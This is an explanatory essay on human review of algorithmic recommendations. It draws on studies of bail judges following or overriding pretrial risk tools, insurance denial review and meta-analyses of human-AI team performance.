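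In bail, legislators set the legal aims, local officials write the matrix, and the judge weighs the harms herself whenever she overrides it. In insurance, the company chooses when its software recommends a denial and how much to spend on review. It bears most of the loss from a wrong approval, but most of the harm from a wrong denial falls on the patient. A review that is worth its cost to the two of them together may therefore not be worth it to the insurer alone, which is an argument for having someone else decide how much review is required. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* calls for error costs that are either estimated or set through a documented policy process, which few people could object to in principle.

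A judge who overrides the tool may disagree with it about how much risk to accept or about how risky the defendant is, and a fair assessment of her decisions has to separate the two. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose the tool would release 70 of 100 defendants and she releases 80. More of hers will probably miss court simply because she released more people, even if she judges people very well. Her 80 should therefore be compared with the 80 defendants the algorithm scores as safest. If hers do worse, the reason is her predictions rather than her leniency.

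### What a person can add

To predict better than the machine, a person needs information it lacks or a better way to use the information they share. The second is harder than most professionals think. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules predict people's behavior at least as well as experts do from the same data, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the research since then. In one meta-analysis of 136 predictions, mechanical methods were clearly better than experts in 46%, about as good in 48%, and clearly worse in less than 6%. In another, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

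The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by adding up 21 factors, worth one point each, much as Kentucky's courts later did. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the prisoners. Of the men expected to succeed on parole, 85% did for one psychiatrist and 80% for the other, compared with 86% for Burgess's method. Of those expected to fail, 30% and 51% did, compared with 51% for Burgess's method. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain," whereas Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

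Recht explains why formulas keep outperforming experts. If a group of people have identical data, the best prediction for each of them depends only on how often the outcome occurs in the group. An expert who treats two of them differently is adding noise. If experts and formulas are then scored by their average success, a good formula wins almost by definition. But the argument assumes that the future resembles the past, and Recht warns that statistical rules become outdated, sometimes within a few years, while the people using them may leave them unchanged for decades.

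The tools in use are also often cruder than the best formula. For instance, a Kentucky judge who saw only a risk band could in principle do better by reading the file.

Still, a person's more promising contribution is information that the machine lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for such information in emergency rooms, where doctors decide whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient. They sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members had the same nine facts, so that no formula using only those facts could tell them apart. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions were still related to which patients later had a bad outcome. The same was true among patients with the same score, at most values of the score. Presumably the doctors had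 noticed something when they examined the patients. But most of the 669 groups had only a handful of members, so the researchers could not tell for which kinds of patient the doctor's opinion was most useful.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that a person can have information the algorithm lacks and still predict badly overall. Her low accuracy is a reason not to let her decide alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring what she knows. By contrast, an insurance reviewer who reads only the machine's summary may be very competent but has no facts that the software lacked. A five-minute call to the patient's physical therapist would probably add more than another hour with the summary.

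The value of extra information depends on whether it can change the decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this value as the gain from making the best use of the machine's prediction and the new information together, compared with the best use of the prediction alone. Its example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, and carrying one for nothing is a loss of 50, so it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above one in three. If the forecast is 30%, the better choice is to leave it at home, with an expected loss of 30. But suppose a look out of the window is equally likely to show dark clouds, which mean a 50% chance of rain, or a clear sky, which means 10%. Taking the umbrella under dark clouds (expected loss 25) and leaving it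 under a clear sky (10) gives an average loss of 17.5, so looking is worth 12.5. If looking could only move the chance to 28% or 32%, it would be worth nothing, because the better choice would be to leave the umbrella at home either way.

Information that a judge has and the algorithm lacks can make decisions worse. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, only a minority of judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. These more skilled judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way as the others did, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, they said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the less skilled judges said they gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The survey is only suggestive because it relies on judges' accounts of themselves. Court records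 also showed that the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

People can also go wrong by counting the same fact twice. Suppose a judge puts the odds that a defendant will miss court at 1 to 4, then learns that he missed a hearing last year and triples them to 3 to 4, or 43%. Next she sees a high risk score. If the score is high only because of that hearing, it should not change her estimate, but if she treats it as fresh evidence and triples the odds again, she gets 9 to 4, or 69%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can make accurate advice harmful. In its model, advice helps when the machine and the person draw on mostly different evidence. With a moderate overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until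 it improves. With a large overlap, it is always better for either the person or the machine to decide alone. As the machine improves, letting it decide alone eventually becomes the best choice in every case, assuming people never learn to use its advice better.

To avoid this error, people need to know what information the machine used. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports that in many workplaces people don't have a clear idea of what information the algorithm has. A judge can look up the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment, which gives her an advantage over anyone using a less open tool.

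### Do people and machines do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as judges and reviewers mostly do, this shortfall was 0.27.

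The average combines two opposite results. Compared with the better of the two working alone, combining people and AI lost 0.54 when the AI was better and gained 0.46 when people were better. One research team had participants do several tasks with the same kind of interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so participants would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits the condition for useful review, which depends on a large gap between h and f.

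Later work mostly supports the main result, with some qualifications. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis*, an update by the same three researchers published in October 2026, covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, or 0.20 without outliers. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations had made no significant difference in the first analysis, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples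 by hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason the combination falls short. Across 35,613 judgments from 416 people, those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose, so the advice itself lowered h. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. Insurers would most want to send these low-confidence cases to a person, but that review may do little to correct the AI's errors if the reviewer sees its answers.

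These findings don't determine what a court or an insurer should do. The update excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover tools like the Public Safety Assessment. Both analyses pool very different tasks, and results vary enormously between experiments. They also measure performance rather than the harm errors do, and a reviewer who raises total errors from 100 to 130 can still be worth having if the errors do less harm overall. The better of human or machine alone is also a demanding standard, because an organization has to know in advance which is better.

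### When a case is unusual

A tool that is right 90% of the time overall can be less accurate for some kinds of patients. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommended denials concern people who live alone up several flights of stairs, which the software has no field for, and 16 of those 20 are wrong. The tool's overall accuracy is still 90%, but a reviewer who knows about the stairs should reverse all 20 denials unless a wrong approval is more than four times as bad as a wrong denial.

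Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted this, but asked how often experts are right when they say a case is different. If an expert's exceptions do worse than the table, he wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him." The same test applies to the reviewer in the first example, who reversed 150 denials and was right about 60 of them, or 40%. Her reversals are worth having if 0.4 × D exceeds 0.6 × A, which again requires a wrong denial to be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong approval.

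Recht objects to letting the actuary make the final decision. Averages matter to whoever runs the system, but the person affected cares about what happens to her, and a doctor or trial judge may consider benefits that no score measures. The objection is persuasive when the decision involves more than the predicted outcome, such as whether a defendant's children have anyone else to look after them. It is weaker as a defense of a hunch about the outcome itself, because one can check that hunch against what happened, at least for the people who were released.

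The young man in the bail example missed a hearing last year, and his score reflects that he missed it but not why. If the judge knows he was in the hospital that day, she has good reason to discount the points for the missed hearing, because the tool lacks that fact and it bears directly on whether he will come back. If he only seems sincere to her, she has much less to go on. Many defendants seem sincere, and before relying on that impression she would need to know how often the ones she released came back.

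## Do judges follow pretrial risk assessments?

Pretrial recommendations influence judges, but judges often override them. In Kentucky, a recommendation against money bail made judges about 50% more likely to release people without it, yet they still set money bail in about half of the cases with that recommendation.

### What Kentucky changed in 2011

A Kentucky law of June 2011 added a recommendation to the pretrial risk assessment without changing its questions or points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Most studies cannot separate the two because courts usually introduce them at the same time.

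Albright (2024), an earlier draft of the same paper, explains how Kentucky's judges set bail. A pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, described the defendant and the alleged offense, and gave the risk level. The judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charges. After June 2011, a judge who wanted money bail for a defendant rated low or moderate risk had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

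The officers had some influence over the score. They counted an address as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's cell phone, confirmed it. The young man in the bail example had 11 points. If only four people had confirmed his address, he would have had 13, and if the officer had also failed to verify his means of support, he would have had 14 and lost the recommendation.

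The legislature was asking judges to release many more defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way. Albright calculates that the recommendation would have matched judges' existing practice if it had covered only scores below 4, rather than all scores below 14.

She had data on about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Her first method compares low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases relative to the high-risk ones. The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points from 60% among defendants who scored 0, and by 10 percentage points from 18% among those who scored 13.

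Her second method compares only defendants near a cutoff. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after the law only the first had a recommendation in his favor. The judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and those with 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracts the gap in money bail before the law from the gap after it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often defendants just below each cutoff avoided money bail.

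| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (13 and 14 points), where only the lower score gained a recommendation | 6.1 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| Low/moderate (5 and 6 points), where both scores gained one | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.6 |

The increase of 7.6 points may be too high. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright uses the lower cutoff to estimate how many. The recommendation was the same on both sides of it, so any growth in that gap should come from judges who had newly started to use the levels. The earlier gap was 81% of the later one, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 81% of cases. If all of them had been, the earlier gap at the upper cutoff would have been about 6.1 / 0.81 = 7.5 points, and the effect of the recommendation alone is then

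13.7 − 7.5 = 6.2 points.

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of nearly 40%. In the 2025 version, Albright puts the effect for borderline cases at 30–40% and treats the 50% from her first method as an upper bound. McKay's article for the Minneapolis Fed gives the older figure of 50%. The estimates from before the law are imprecise because they rest on less than three months of data.

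The most convincing result concerns people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no points on the risk assessment. They had no convictions, no pending case and no missed hearings, so judges can hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk". Yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The judges partly deferred to the recommendation. Without it, they would have set money bail for about 69 of every 100 defendants it covered. The recommendation changed their decision for about 15 of those 69. A researcher who knew only that judges overrode the recommendation half the time might have concluded that it had very little effect.

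### Who takes the blame

Kentucky's recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they already had the risk level, so it seems to have done more than tell them how risky a defendant was. Albright argues that it made the judge less exposed to blame for a failed release, which is more visible than a needless detention.

In her model, the judge weighs what each of these mistakes would cost her reputation. Let *m* be the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again if released without money bail, and *B* the blame the judge then faces. Let *d* be the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and *J* what it costs her to have jailed him. She sets money bail if

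d × J < m × B.

Suppose that m is 20%, d is 50%, J is 1 and B is 4. The judge's expected loss is 0.5 (d × J) if she sets money bail and 0.8 (m × B) if she releases the defendant, so she sets bail. If the legislature recommends release, she can point to the law when something goes wrong. If that halves the blame (B) to 2, her expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and she chooses release, even though she thinks the defendant is as risky as before.

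Judges do sometimes blame the law for their decisions to release people. Albright cites reporting from New York City, where judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Advice to detain should have the opposite effect, leaving a judge who ignores it more open to blame. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed six people. The district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

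Elections offer a rough test of Albright's account, because a visible mistake can hurt a judge more when an election is near. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This result fits that account, but judges worried about voters might detain more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation.

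The Kentucky results are also compatible with other motives. Some judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, regardless of who would be blamed. Others may have taken the recommendation as information about how much risk the state would accept, or found it easier not to have to give a reason. Albright says only that her results are consistent with a change in the consequences of mistakes. But the results do rule out the idea that advice influences judges only by improving their predictions.

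Hausman, in a study she cites, found a similar pattern in immigration detention. Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its tool stopped recommending release. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the end of those recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

### The same advice for Black and white defendants

Before the law took effect, 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants in Kentucky avoided money bail. Albright's 2024 draft finds that the recommendation raised this rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants, opening a gap between Black and white defendants with the same score.

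Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if judges had always followed the recommendation. Albright estimates that this gap would have been 3.3 points, compared with the actual gap of 9.3 points.

Most of the difference was between judges. When Albright compares Black and white defendants who had the same judge, it shrinks by three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher had a response about 4 points weaker, compared with an average effect of 15. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a similar pattern in who was released. According to Albright's summary, the reform had no remaining effect on racial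 disparities once Stevenson allowed for a separate trend in each court.

Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from political blame in racially mixed places. This is speculative, because over half of Kentucky's counties have fewer than 5% Black defendants, and the counties with many mostly differ in other ways too. When she controls for whether a county is rural, the link between how judges respond and the race of their defendants is no longer statistically significant. Whatever the reason, judges were free to follow the recommendation unevenly, and this widened a racial gap even though defendants across the state with the same score got the same recommendation.

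### Overrides in New York City

Data from New York City show how often judges depart from a tool that is simple, public and, by the usual measures, fairly accurate. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. Before each one, staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interviewed the defendant in a holding cell and assigned a score from 0 to 25, with higher scores indicating a greater likelihood of attending every court date. The judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer received the result. The tool recommended release on recognizance (going home on a promise to return, without bail or supervision), advised against it, or suggested that the judge consider all options.

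| Most serious charge | Share recommended for release on recognizance | How often judges granted it when recommended | How often judges withheld it when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |

Among people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for unconditional release, judges granted it to 30%, ordered supervised release for 29%, and set bail or ordered detention for 41%.

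In felony cases, judges agreed with the tool far more often when it advised caution. The table doesn't establish that they defer to harsh advice and resist lenient advice, because judges withheld release on recognizance in 75% of violent felony cases. Even a judge who never looked at the tool would have agreed with most of its advice against it. The people the tool advised against releasing also tended to have convictions or missed hearings that the judge could see without the tool.

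Bronx judges were more lenient than those in other boroughs towards people charged with nonviolent felonies, whatever the tool recommended. They followed 72% of its recommendations to release in these cases, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. They followed 67% of its recommendations against release, compared with at least 91% elsewhere. A high rate of agreement with the tool can therefore be a misleading sign of deference.

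How often judges followed the tool's advice to release someone depended heavily on the charge. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges released 48% of those accused of assault and 11% of those accused of firearm or weapons offenses. When New York judges decide whether to set bail, they may consider only whether the person will return to court, not whether he is dangerous, and Goh and colleagues point out that people charged with violent felonies return more often than others. But since 2022 the law has also required judges to consider, in every case, any history of using or possessing a gun. A judge who sets bail in a gun case may therefore be following that requirement, or she may be worried about danger, which the law forbids her to consider.

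Judges also gave extra weight to facts that the score already included. They were less likely to follow a recommendation to release someone with past warrants or convictions, or with no current address. Goh and colleagues regard this as overrating those risks, which is the double counting described in the previous section. People with lower scores do miss court more often, but the judges' response was out of proportion to the difference. In the tool's latest validation, 96% of people with a perfect score attended every court date, compared with 93% of those with 23 or 24 points. Among people charged with violent felonies, judges released 39% of those with a perfect score and 29% of those with 23 or 24 points.

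For violent felonies, the tool recommended release for almost equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants (78%, 78% and 77%). Judges followed the recommendation for 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9 when the charge, criminal history, housing and other recorded facts were held constant. Goh and colleagues caution that these results don't necessarily indicate overt bias, because judges may be relying on factors they wrongly believe predict missed hearings.

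Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, an interview with one of the report's three authors, describes judges in its headline as "ignoring" the tool. The data don't show whether a judge who departed from a recommendation had read and rejected it or never looked at it. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this, so they use the word "alignment". They also argue for training judges to follow the tool more. Arnold Ventures, which developed the Public Safety Assessment, funded the research.

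### Why judges differ

Judges vary widely in how often they follow pretrial risk assessments. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often individual judges followed recommendations to release defendants. Fifteen percent of the judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often she followed the recommendations, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe about the judges.

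When judges departed from the advice, it was often because they weighed criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool did, much as in New York. The judges who followed the advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Part of that difference is true by definition, because following advice to release means releasing people. But recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the advice more. Anwar and colleagues infer that the judges who followed it least could release more people without endangering the public, which holds only if both groups had similar defendants.

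*Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan's survey of judges about risk assessment in sentencing, also found that attitudes were split and use varied widely. Esthappan's study of judges and pretrial algorithms found that they neither adopted nor rejected the advice wholesale, according to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024). Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examined judges' resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she found that professionals resist algorithms partly because of the organizations they work in and partly because of their personal opinions of the software.

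Older research reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that American bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a British experiment, a simple rule using only two factors best described how three quarters of the participants made bail decisions. A judge who overrides a risk tool may therefore be following a different shortcut rather than weighing the whole case more carefully.

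The recommendation may have had such a clear effect in Kentucky partly because no prosecutor was on the phone call asking for bail, and the officer who reported the risk level was the judge's main source of information. In New York, judges also hear from two lawyers. Goh and colleagues think prosecutors' policies may account for some of the differences between boroughs, but they could not test this.

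Good design does not seem to be enough to overcome these pressures. The behavioral design organization ideas42 helped New York redesign its tool, and its *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) explains that the organization used behavioral science to ensure that judges would adopt the tool. In 2021, judges followed 31% of the tool's recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies.

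### Whether the effect lasts

The Kentucky reform seems to have changed bail decisions more than it changed the jail population. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, close to Albright's estimate, in the months after the state made risk assessment mandatory. But according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were incarcerated.

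These findings are compatible because Albright measured whether judges set money bail, not whether defendants went to jail. A defendant who can pay $500 goes home whether or not the judge sets bail at that amount, although having to pay still matters to him. Judges can also change their decisions for the people most likely to get out anyway.

From 2003, a sentencing tool in Virginia recommended that judges divert some low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines how judges responded. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, judges often overrode the tool, and its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the advice implied.

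New York may have had a similar decline. The city introduced its current tool in late 2019. Goh and colleagues report that in violent felony cases, judges followed its release recommendations 44% of the time until the pandemic began in March 2020. The rate was 33% at the end of that year, 31% in 2021 and 30% in 2023. But the pandemic and a new bail law disrupted the courts in 2020, so the fall may have little to do with judges tiring of the tool. The pandemic is a less obvious explanation in Queens, where the rate fell from 38% to 27% between 2021 and 2023.

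Albright's data end two years after Kentucky's law took effect, which leaves open whether the recommendation kept its influence there.

### Do judges rely on the tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance." They cite the frequent overrides, the fading effect in Virginia, and a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time but made errors about as often as without it. They think this should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias, but they want more research on how judges' behavior changes over time.

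Judges do not automatically follow pretrial risk assessments. Nothing in the court data resembles the flight simulator study, where students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. But a small average effect is weak evidence against deference. Suppose a tool leads judges to release 10 of 100 defendants they would have jailed, and to jail 10 others they would have released. The number in jail would stay the same, so a comparison of overall detention rates would miss all 20 changed decisions.

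The research shows some influence on judges that an average hides. Kentucky's judges responded much more strongly in some counties than in others. Judges facing re-election briefly followed advice to detain and then stopped, which would barely affect a figure for the whole year. The review's discussion of how judges respond to advice also leaves out Albright's study, the clearest evidence that a recommendation alone can change what judges do.

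The average effect may also be more than "modest". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with a "small" reduction in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of a group would otherwise have been incarcerated, that ratio would reduce the share to 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to discount the result than the size of the effect.

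In most documented overrides, judges rejected advice to be lenient, whether that meant releasing someone in New York, forgoing money bail in Kentucky, or diverting an offender from prison in Virginia. Judges have a reason to resist such advice, because a failed release is visible and they may be blamed for it. People who worry about automation bias in court usually have the opposite case in mind, where a judge jails someone because a computer labeled him high risk, and following that advice protects the judge. New York's judges followed advice against unconditional release in 96% of violent felony cases, but it is unknown how many of those decisions the advice changed.

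These studies also can't identify automation bias, because court records don't show which recommendations were mistaken. The closest evidence comes from the Maryland sentencing research, in which judges accepted some mistaken recommendations and tended to discount others. Kentucky's judges did defer, but to a policy that elected legislators had chosen, and a judge who follows the law's advice to stop requiring money bail from a first-time misdemeanor defendant hasn't obviously made an error. Researchers could learn more from a randomized trial if they analyzed advice to release and advice to detain separately.

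## Are bail decisions better with the algorithm?

Most judges in one large American city would have made better bail decisions by following their risk tool, but in a randomized trial in Wisconsin, the tool's recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies counted mistakes differently.

### The missing outcomes

If a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because only defendants who are released can be labeled a success or a failure.

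Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court. A tool would also release 80, including 70 of the same people, but it would jail 10 she released and release 10 she jailed. Of the 70 that both would release, 8 missed court, as did 4 of the 10 the tool would have jailed. The tool's total is therefore 8 plus however many of the 10 people she jailed would have missed court if released. That could be any number from 0 to 10, so the tool's failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 22.5%, compared with 15% for the judge.

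A researcher might estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released by looking at released defendants with the same scores. But the judge may have jailed those 10 for a reason missing from the records, such as a threat against a witness, that makes them riskier than released defendants with the same scores. Assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail doesn't help much either. When Angelova and colleagues tried this with their data, they could say only that the share of judges who did worse than the tool was between 0% and 98%.

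Researchers can address the problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, its judges all get similar defendants. When a lenient judge releases 95 out of 100, researchers can see how nearly all of them behave, including some whom a stricter judge would have jailed. They can then use the tool to choose 15 of those 95 to jail hypothetically, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 out of 100 released by a stricter judge. Everyone in both groups went free, so all the outcomes are known.

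The modern case for algorithms in bail begins with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It used differences between judges to simulate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen whom to jail. In the simulation, the city could have jailed the same number of people and had less crime, or jailed fewer people with no more crime. Angelova and colleagues describe the study as influential evidence that an algorithm can do substantially better than a judge working alone.

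But a simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues also used a far more complex algorithm than the point scales found in most courts. That difference may not matter much, because the simple tool that Angelova and colleagues studied predicted misconduct almost as well as an algorithm of Kleinberg's type.

### When judges can overrule the tool

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. (Detention here includes staying in jail because of unpaid bail.)

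To estimate how the tool would have done alone, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of her released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%, which gave an expected misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants went free. They repeated this for only the defendants below a given score to estimate how the tool would have done if it had released just those people.

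Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues calculate that the tool's choices, at those rates, would have led to about 300 fewer missed hearings and new arrests a year in the city.

They also report that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, which is harder to believe. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or had a new arrest. If the rate for everyone would have been 14.7%, the rate among the people they jailed would have been only about

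(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%.

That would mean the judges were jailing people who were safer, on average, than the ones they released. This is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the 9% could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more secure. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

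The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They were no more experienced, and their politics were no different. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background clearly mattered. The better judges set money bail less often and used conditions such as drug treatment or counseling more often, which fits their answers in the survey described earlier.

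The weaker judges also reacted more strongly after hearing a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next few work periods, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. These other defendants were no riskier than before, so the weaker judges were reacting to the earlier case.

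Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so some of the difference between judges is skill rather than luck. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

### The trial in Dane County

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a tool with the tool alone, so their data can't show whether the judges would have done worse without the tool. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withholding it in others. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues say they believe this was the first randomized trial of risk scores with a real judge.

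A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond," which lets the defendant go home on a signed promise to return.

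The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people from its first year. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the printout, and Imai and colleagues conclude that it had little overall effect. But the previous section warned that an average can hide changes in both directions. The percentages below are calculated from counts published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

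| What the tool recommended | Cash bail when the judge had no printout | Cash bail when the judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| **All cases** | **25%** | **26%** |

The printout seems to have made the judge more lenient when it advised leniency and stricter when it advised bail. Overall, the judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its advice and in 75.5% when shown it, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2. Most of the agreement was therefore not deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the tool in 70% of cases in this trial, but that figure matches the agreement rate when the judge had not seen the recommendation.

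Random assignment also gives a way around selective labels. Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge releases 750 of them on a signature bond. Of those released, 600 come back without the tool and 620 come back with it. No one knows how many of each 1,000 would have come back if all of them had gone free, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. So with the tool, about 20 fewer people who would have come back faced needless cash bail. There were also 20 fewer failures among the people released, so the tool removed about 40 errors in all, even though the total number of errors remains unknown.

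Ben-Michael and colleagues made this calculation with the real data and found no significant change in errors, whether they counted missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. The printout changed some of the judge's decisions, but the new decisions were apparently wrong about as often as the old ones.

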